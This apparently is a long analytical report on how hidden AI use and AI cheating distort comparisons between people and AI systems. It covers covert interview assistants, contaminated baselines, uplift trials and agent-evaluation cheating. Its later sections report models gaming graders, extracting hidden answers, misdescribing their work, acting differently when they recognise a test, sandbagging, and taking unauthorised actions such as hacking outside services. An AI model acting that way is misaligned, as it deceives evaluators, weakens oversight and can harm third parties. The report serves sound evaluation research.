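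Before the exam, several students worried that the software wouldn't understand their accents. Afterwards, one international student said the difficulty was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Ruth would have the same problem with a human examiner, and an oral exam that rewards quick, fluent answers could underrate her more than the essay did. Ipeirotis and Rizakos haven't tested whether their grades are equally accurate for different groups of students. In Bar-Ilan's typed exam, pronunciation doesn't matter and students can choose Hebrew or English, although some people also take longer to type.

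Human examiners differ in strictness. Challen and Zilles cite a study of a British medical exam in which these differences alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Examiners can also be influenced by who the candidate is. The judgements of Duolingo's proctors, for example, varied with the test-taker's nationality.

The usual remedy is to ask everyone the same questions and mark the answers against a shared scheme. The evidence for this is mixed. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite reviews finding that oral exams become more reliable when examiners share a rubric and criteria set in advance. But in a study cited by Challen and Zilles, 28 people who marked programming assignments with a shared rubric hardly agreed. The assignments were written, so the study doesn't directly test structured orals, but it suggests that a rubric helps only if examiners interpret it the same way. United Nations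 University's *The New Arms Race* recommends standard questions for job interviews and says they reduce bias, but it reports no experiment to support this.

Fixed questions also make it easier for Carl to recite a script, because the examiner can't follow up an unexpected answer. But NYU's students complained that adaptive questions were unfair. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same core questions and let the examiner follow up within set limits. A second examiner could then mark a corrected transcript, which would remove the effect of accent, though not of hesitant grammar.

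### Job interviews and live assistants

This questioning assumes that the answers come from the candidate. NYU's students recorded themselves taking their exam at home, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they can't fully prevent a second AI from feeding answers through a headset. Employers already face this problem in video interviews. *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* (Rumage, 2026) describes assistants that transcribe the interviewer's question and show the candidate an answer within seconds, in a window that doesn't appear when the candidate shares a screen. One founder, Cristina Flaschen, saw the text reflected in the glasses of an applicant who had also struggled to elaborate on the company his CV said he had co-founded.

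A covert assistant makes a fluent answer much weaker evidence. Suppose that, without one, 80% of qualified candidates and 10% of unqualified ones would answer a technical question well. A good answer then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of being qualified. If half of the unqualified candidates use an assistant that lets 80% of them answer well, 45% of unqualified candidates give a good answer, and the ratio falls to 1.8. (These figures are invented too.)

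Interviewers have responded with questions about experience. One recruiter asks machine-learning engineers to describe the first failure of a system they built, because real engineers tend to have stories of things going wrong. Another thought a sales candidate's answers sounded too polished and gave her a role-play, which she did badly. Such questions probably help, but these anecdotes come from interviewers who caught somebody, and nobody knows how many candidates went undetected. Pauses and shifting eyes are worse evidence, because a nervous candidate may look away and someone translating the question in her head will pause before answering.

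The scale of the problem is uncertain. In a 2025 survey by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, 20% of US workers said they had secretly used AI in a job interview. Vijayvergiya (2026), in *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026*, reports that Fabric, which sells detection software, flagged 38.5% of candidates in 19,368 interviews on its own platform. The software flagged anyone it gave more than a 40% probability of cheating, so even if its probabilities are accurate, a candidate just above that threshold probably didn't cheat. Vijayvergiya claims that the software catches 85% of cases but doesn't say how Fabric established who had cheated. If the 85% figure is right and the software never flags honest candidates, about 45% of candidates cheated. If it also flags 30% of honest candidates, about 15% did. Vijayvergiya also reports that 61% of the flagged candidates scored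 well enough to pass, but some of them may have been good candidates who didn't cheat.

Large employers, including Google, Cisco and McKinsey, now invite more candidates to interview in person. Amazon and Google tell applicants not to use AI and disqualify those they catch, while Meta is experimenting with coding interviews that provide an AI assistant. Flaschen lets applicants use AI in a two-hour coding test at her office, but they have to talk through their reasoning and debug the code with her team. She would almost certainly reject anyone who had to type the team's questions into a chatbot to answer them.

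## Unaided human performance in AI research

Researchers who test AI systems often need to know what people can do without AI. A human baseline measures how well people do a task, for comparison with an AI system on the same task. An uplift trial randomly assigns some people to work with AI and others, the control group, to work without it. The difference between the groups estimates how much the AI helps. Governments and AI companies use such trials to judge, for example, whether a model would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. If people in the baseline or the control group secretly use AI, the comparison makes AI look less capable than it is.

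### How hidden AI use distorts a comparison

Suppose that 20% of people can do a task unaided and 50% can do it with AI, so the true gain is 30 percentage points. If a third of the control group secretly uses AI and does as well as the assisted group, the control group's success rate is

2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 50% = 30%,

and the measured gain is only 20 points. In general, if a share c of the control group uses AI, the trial measures (1 − c) times the true gain. The trial also needs more participants, because the number required to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. Detecting 20 points instead of 30 takes about 2.25 times as many people.

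The table adds a human baseline for an AI system that succeeds 40% of the time on its own.

| | Nobody cheats | A third of the unaided group uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the "unaided" group | 20% | 30% |
| Success of people given AI | 50% | 50% |
| Measured gain from AI | 30 points | 20 points |
| AI system's lead over people | 20 points | 10 points |

A weaker system that succeeded 25% of the time would seem to be worse than people when it was really better.

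A researcher who knew c could correct the measured gain by dividing it by 1 − c. But c is rarely known, and the correction assumes that people who cheat benefit from AI as much as everyone else. If the people who benefit most are also the most likely to cheat, the corrected gain will still be too low.

Even honest participants may get help from AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions and tools as the system they are compared with. If those tools include a search engine, people may see an AI-written answer above the search results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore suggests restricting which search engines a control group can use.

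### Crowd workers

Researchers often collect human answers from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector on human summaries from a 2019 study of the same task and on summaries by ChatGPT. The detector flagged 46% of the 46 new summaries at a threshold of 50% probability, and 33% at a threshold of 98%. Because the sample was small, the stricter estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 45%. But logs of the workers' typing support it, since the detector flagged none of the five summaries written without pasting anything.

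The instructions didn't mention AI, so these workers broke no rule. But a researcher who used their summaries as a human baseline would have been measuring ChatGPT's performance in at least a third of the summaries.

Asking workers not to use AI reduced its use only slightly in a follow-up study on the recruitment site Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 720 workers to different instructions and obstacles. They estimated that 27.6% used a language model when nothing discouraged it, and 24.0% when the instructions asked them not to. The rate fell to about 16% when the researchers also disabled copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Workers' own admissions were a poor measure of AI use, since only 11 of the 31 who left clear evidence of using a chatbot, such as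 finishing impossibly fast, admitted it.

The direct request also seemed to make the human summaries worse. Among summaries the detector classed as human, those written after the request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The request may have discouraged people from trying hard, or it may have removed AI help that the detector had been missing. If the second explanation is right, the lower quality is closer to what people can do without AI.

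### AI agents in online surveys

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that could complete a whole survey by itself. It gave coherent answers and passed his attention checks and tests for AI. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a person.

Westwood's experiment didn't measure how many real respondents are agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent that can complete one survey may still be unable to maintain a credible account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their distinction is still good, because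 a platform's checks might stop agents that can complete a single survey.

Prolific later funded its own study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly all measures, so the researchers suspect the flagged answers came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood, who declined to take part, points out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't check its tool.

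In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person. They kept five that these people rarely failed but commercial AI agents often failed, including an analysis of typing and an instruction in invisible text. In person, 2.4% of people failed at least one of the five. Online, the share who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific, which wasn't significantly different from the in-person rate, to 41% on MTurk. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance evaded detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That cost offers some protection against people who cheat for money, at least until agents become cheaper.

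Both studies suggest that MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026, is much worse than its competitors. But a platform with few agents can still produce a contaminated baseline. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many may have had innocent reasons, but one answer contained the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". People are probably more tempted to ask a chatbot when they face a difficult benchmark question than when they answer an opinion survey, so the survey figures may understate the problem for human baselines.

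### Control groups in uplift trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One contrasted these trials with drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. Anyone in an uplift trial can open a chatbot at home. Control participants can also learn what the AI advised by talking to people in the other group. Assigning whole classes or teams to one condition reduces such leaks but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

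In one of the most tightly controlled trials, which ran for eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half could use language models and the internet. The other half, the control group, could use only the internet, on supplied devices that blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI for help with the study.

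Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. Hidden AI use is unlikely to explain why the AI group did no better, because in the simple model it shrinks the measured gain without reversing it, and excluding the four people changed no conclusion. The low success rates are a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

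*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had weaker controls but found a much larger effect. Novices who used language models to solve biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate as those without them. The researchers logged every use of the models on their own platform but couldn't see whether anyone used a chatbot elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were hourly staff working on site with no bonus for correct answers. This is plausible. If some did cheat, the true gain was probably even larger, so hidden AI use is a more serious objection to a trial that finds little benefit than to one that finds a lot.

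### Developers who won't work without AI

Researchers can also lose the unaided comparison because people refuse to take part. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (METR, 2026). In August 2025 it began a new experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

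More developers than before declined to join METR's study because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide a large gain from AI. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and three that take 20 hours each alone but two hours each with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 95 hours to 41, a saving of 57%. If she submits only the first seven, the experiment will show no saving.

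In METR's raw estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with effects ranging from a substantial reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Stricter enforcement wouldn't have solved this problem and might have driven more developers away.

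### What the safeguards cost

Supervision on site is probably the best protection, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) considers direct observation necessary for safety as well as data collection. But it limits who can take part. Hong and colleagues needed people who were free for 39 four-hour sessions, and 81% of their participants were undergraduates. Their control group also worked with an internet that few people still use, without AI search summaries or any way to message a friend. (The earlier section on supervised exams covers the weaknesses of webcams.)

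Recording the screen or the computer's commands lets other people check whether a participant followed the rules, though it won't show someone using a chatbot on a phone. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which people tried to reproduce the computations of 20 scientific papers, with and without AI help, and published detailed logs of both kinds of session. Its five participants were all co-authors, so they had little reason to cheat, but they may have worked differently because they knew what the study was testing. Recording people unconnected to the study in their homes would give a more typical sample but raise privacy concerns.

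Pay involves a similar trade-off. A bonus for good results gives participants a realistic reason to try hard, but gives the control group a reason to cheat. Flat hourly pay removes that temptation, but participants who don't try hard will produce a baseline that is too low, which makes AI look better than it is. METR also thinks that cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50 contributed to the refusals, and it is considering shorter experiments with higher pay.

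Some researchers offer an amnesty after the trial, so that participants can admit using AI without penalty and have their data excluded. If admissions are as rare as they were among Veselovsky's crowd workers, this would miss most of the cheating. Excluding people can also bias the result. If the people who cheat are mostly the ones who were struggling, removing them leaves stronger people in the control group, while the AI group keeps its weaker participants.

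A baseline from before ChatGPT avoids hidden chatbot use, so Veselovsky and his colleagues could rely on the 2019 summaries. But researchers can reuse old data only for old tasks, and people's unaided performance may have changed since then. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that even brief use of a language model can hinder people's later work without one.

### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic had trouble telling human ability from AI ability when hiring, even though it allowed applicants to use AI. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes a take-home test that Hume designed after the company began looking in late 2023 for more performance engineers, who make code run faster. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. Hume wanted the test to resemble the job, and he expected a long problem to be too hard for AI to solve completely. About 1,000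 people took the test over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team.

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, started a second version of the test there, and cut the limit to two hours. That version worked for several months, until he tried an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded that no further improvement was possible. When Hume told it what speed was achievable, it found the necessary trick, and at two hours it matched the best score any applicant had achieved in that time.

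That applicant had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the new model, which had a hint from Hume, was being compared with a person using an older model rather than with an unaided person. The hint may not have mattered much, since Opus 4.5 also beat the human scores in a more rigorous test with Anthropic's internal software. The simpler problem for hiring was that a top score no longer showed that the applicant had contributed anything.

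Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Others suggested requiring applicants to do substantially better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared that their best strategy would be to watch Claude work.

Hume first tried a harder problem based on his own work, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Engineers on many platforms had faced similar problems, so Claude probably had plenty of relevant training data. Hume then wrote a set of puzzles, inspired by a series of video games, that used a tiny, unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and colleagues confirmed that people could still do better than Claude on the full set. Early scores matched the quality of applicants'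 past work well.

Hume regrets that the new test no longer resembles the job and writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Giving up realism may have helped only for a short time, because Anthropic has released stronger models since he tested the puzzles on Opus 4.5.

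## AI systems whose test scores are too high

A comparison between people and an AI system can be unreliable even when no one in the human baseline used AI, because the system's own score can be wrong. Since early 2025, testers have found many cases in which a system got credit for tasks it didn't really do. In one 2026 evaluation, testers couldn't tell whether the longest tasks a model could handle were ones that take people 11 hours or more than 270 hours.

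### How an agent test works

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and decide what to do next based on what they return. Evaluators give it a written task and an environment to work in, usually a virtual computer with the files it needs. When the agent finishes, a program called a grader scores the result. A transcript records what the agent wrote and did.

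A grader usually checks something simpler than the ability evaluators want to measure. For example, evaluators use SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, to measure whether agents can fix bugs, but the grader only checks whether the changed code passes certain tests. In December 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a review by its staff members Hamin and Edelman. The review defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it.

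Solution contamination occurs when an agent finds information during the test that gives away the answer. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified are old, so an agent with internet access may find the corrected code online. Grader gaming occurs when an agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended task, for instance by removing a failing check instead of fixing the bug that makes it fail.

Training-data contamination happens before the test, when a benchmark's questions or answers are in the text a model learns from. CAISI points out that solution contamination can occur even if the benchmark is newer than the model. Removing internet access stops an agent from looking up an answer but not from remembering one. A lookup also leaves a trace in the transcript, while a remembered answer may look like good work.

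By CAISI's definition, an agent can cheat without breaking a stated rule, since a copied answer inflates the score either way.

### CAISI's review of its own tests

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search for cheating in transcripts that CAISI had collected for other purposes. Three AI reviewers read each transcript alongside the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and an average of 5 or more counted as a detection. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

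| Benchmark | How models got undeserved passes | Type | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding published answers | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fitting the code to the tests or disabling checks | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashing a server without using the intended weakness | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

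Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 found such solutions online and used them in three runs, and its predecessor o3 did so in one. The instructions did not prohibit this.

An average over several models can hide a larger problem with one of them. CAISI ran five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of successful test-fitting came from o4-mini. This made its score about one percentage point too high, which could change its ranking if another model's score is close. The CVE-Bench cases were concentrated in particular tasks, where several models found the same loopholes.

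Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked guessed at a flag on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. Some models also edited the tests in SWE-bench, but this didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores the tests before running them. How much an agent's shortcuts inflate its score therefore depends partly on how well the evaluators built the test.

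CAISI's *Background* to the review describes larger effects elsewhere. Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. This design avoids difficult judgements about transcripts but probably overstates cheating on ordinary tasks, where an agent can also succeed honestly.

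### Attempts to cheat in AISI's tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers five models on hacking tasks similar to Cybench's. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly prohibited it. It counted all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so its figures are not comparable with CAISI's.

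Every model tried to cheat in some of its 475 runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Random variation alone gives each rate a margin of error of two to three points, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily differ in another sample.

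The more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that cheating depends on the details of training as well as on ability. This is plausible, although five models from two companies are too few to rule out a moderate increase in cheating with ability.

An AI monitor read the transcripts and marked cheating attempts. AISI revised it several times to reduce false positives, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the remaining false positives are rare. But the examples people identified may be easier to recognise than cheating nobody has noticed, so the test may underestimate how much the monitor misses.

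When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often admitted an action but called it permitted, which AISI thinks may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it did not cheat. Suppose a model cheats in 12% of runs, admits half of those cases when asked, and never confesses falsely. Its denial lowers the probability that it cheated in a given run only from 12% to about 6%.

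Evaluators can also read the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the unauthorised action in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other runs, the reasoning discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took that step. Such a passage is strong evidence of cheating, but a model may have cheated even if its reasoning contains no such passage.

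In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, no published result has been affected by undetected cheating. This is somewhat reassuring, but AISI would not know about a case that both its staff and its software had missed.

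### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly cheating can distort a result. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. It times people on a range of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

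log-odds of success = β (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. If t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. With h = 10 hours and β = 0.6, the model would complete about 35% of 20-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks.

A 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 10 hours or can replace somebody for a working day. The hours also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

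METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In some runs, the model extracted information about a task's hidden tests or expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Assumption about those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model would have failed without the shortcut |
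| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | It would have succeeded without the shortcut |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | They would have gone like the remaining runs |

Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating on three, fails without cheating on three, and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators exclude those runs. With β = 0.6, these rates imply time horizons of about 6, 43 and 16 hours.

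The real estimates were even further apart because the tests contain few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. A horizon of 270 hours therefore extrapolates far beyond nearly all the evidence, and METR doesn't consider its tests reliable at that length. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

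No scoring rule can fix this, because the runs don't show what the model would have done without the shortcut. It might have taken the shortcut because it was stuck, or because that was quicker than a solution it could have found. Leaving those runs out would overstate its ability if it cheated mostly when stuck, while counting them as failures would understate its ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it could have solved.

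METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how often the model completes the work properly when left alone. A company choosing a coding agent may care about exactly that. But METR also wants to know whether a model could do dangerous things if it tried, and a run that ended in cheating is poor evidence that it couldn't. The 11.3-hour figure also isn't a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that METR missed still counted as success.

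METR therefore treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. This seems sensible, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

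To measure the ability properly, evaluators would have to close the shortcuts and rerun the tests. Longer tasks would also help with the extrapolation. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs themselves and considered none of them useful. An agent can't pass a task like this by fooling an automatic test, but scoring it takes expert time and depends on the experts' judgement.

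### Closing the shortcuts

Evaluators can prevent much solution contamination by cutting off internet access. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it will run its coding tests fully offline but allow software installation and a short list of approved websites in its hacking tests. It kept some access in the hacking tests because agents also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. A test that removes tools people normally have may underestimate what an agent could do in practice.

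AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had kept access to the open internet in some tests for this reason. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards and, according to Out-Law, had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

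AISI ran a later test entirely in simulation, with language models standing in for the computer systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this newer model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A simulation prevents real harm, but it mainly measures what an agent will attempt, because another model determines whether each attack works.

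A closed environment also has to be secure. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Fixing the grader can prevent some of the remaining shortcuts. Evaluators can restore the original tests before scoring, as SWE-bench does, or add extra tests that the agent never sees. Code written to produce only the expected answers will probably fail extra tests that use different values. But the extra tests no longer prevent cheating if the agent can find them, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did.

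An easier remedy is to write clearer instructions. In its old CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI told agents to use only what they had been given, even though it thought downloading the software's source code was reasonable. The new prompt allows this, but it forbids looking up analyses of the software's weakness and warns that crashing the server by another method will count as failure. METR also thinks the wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat. Rules won't stop a model that recognises a violation and goes ahead anyway, so evaluators have to enforce them in the scoring. Otherwise, a model that obeys the rules gets a lower score than an equally able one that ignores them.

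### Reviewing transcripts

Enforcing the rules usually requires a person or a program to read the transcripts. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers started with runs whose scores were suspiciously high. They then read every run in three groups of tasks where they had found cheating this way, and found many more attempts. Most had not shown up in the scores because so many had failed. No score stands out on pass/fail tasks, so METR had another model look for cheating there. Both methods produced a great many false positives.

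False positives matter less if people check every flag. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 runs contain successful cheating, and that an AI reviewer flags 29 of them along with 5% of the honest runs. Only about one in 18 of its flags is correct, but a person has to read about 530 transcripts instead of 10,000. For this reason, CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too many runs. It then made them more accurate by giving them the intended solutions, examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, and the clearer task rules.

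Using several AI reviewers reduces the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes, but they may all miss the same unfamiliar trick. Publishing transcripts lets outsiders review them too. After users discovered that agents could find future fixes in SWE-bench's version histories, they used published transcripts to check how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes further guidance that CAISI wrote with AISI and others, and AISI's free software for analyzing transcripts.

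### Private tasks and newer models

Keeping tasks private protects against training-data contamination and published answers, but not against a faulty grader. The security company Gray Swan uses private tasks to measure cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. As of early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed that agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

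These rates depend heavily on the scenarios. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different, unfinished benchmark. In some runs that the grader flagged as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions did not match the code. The descriptions looked innocent, so the grader at first seemed to be wrong.

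The same post describes an experiment with a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work and used one unusual environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

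If the result holds more widely, newer models' low cheating rates may partly reflect their ability to recognise a test. That would be harmless for an ability score, since a model that doesn't cheat gets no undeserved credit. But it would be a serious problem for anyone using the same test to predict whether the model will take shortcuts at work, where it isn't told in the prompt that its behaviour is being measured.

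## AI systems whose test scores are too low

An AI system can also score too low by failing tasks it could have done. For instance, a company might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards because the model scored low on a test of hacking ability. In laboratory cases, evaluators can often recover an ability that a model hides, but they can't reliably tell which models are hiding one.

### Three reasons for a low score

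Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a person or AI system can achieve on a test. Evaluators may reword the prompt, provide tools, generate several answers and choose the best, or run the model inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated steps. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

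Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks. That may be all it can solve. It may also be under-elicited, meaning that the test failed to bring out its full ability, perhaps because a tool was broken. Or it may be sandbagging, meaning that it is hiding some of its ability. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but they carry different risks. Users with better tools could get much more out of an under-elicited model, and a sandbagging model might show its full ability only after it has passed the test.

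It is very hard to prove that an ability is absent. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it does so with at least one reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it can ask a model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a low score never rules out an ability, because somebody may find a better prompt later.

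### Refusals and running out of budget

Some low scores have simple causes that evaluators can find by reading transcripts. AISI analysed 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. One model refused the task in about 30% of its attempts. It usually submitted its apology as an answer, and it used the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it refused. An open refusal isn't sandbagging, because the model conceals nothing, but both count as failures in a pass rate. Three other models tended to give up partway, for example by declaring a task impossible or asking the user for more information. The newest models rarely did this.

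Evaluators also stop models before they finish. Most tests limit the total number of tokens a model can read and write. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together.

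| Benchmark | Usual token limit, then the larger one | Gain from more tokens | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
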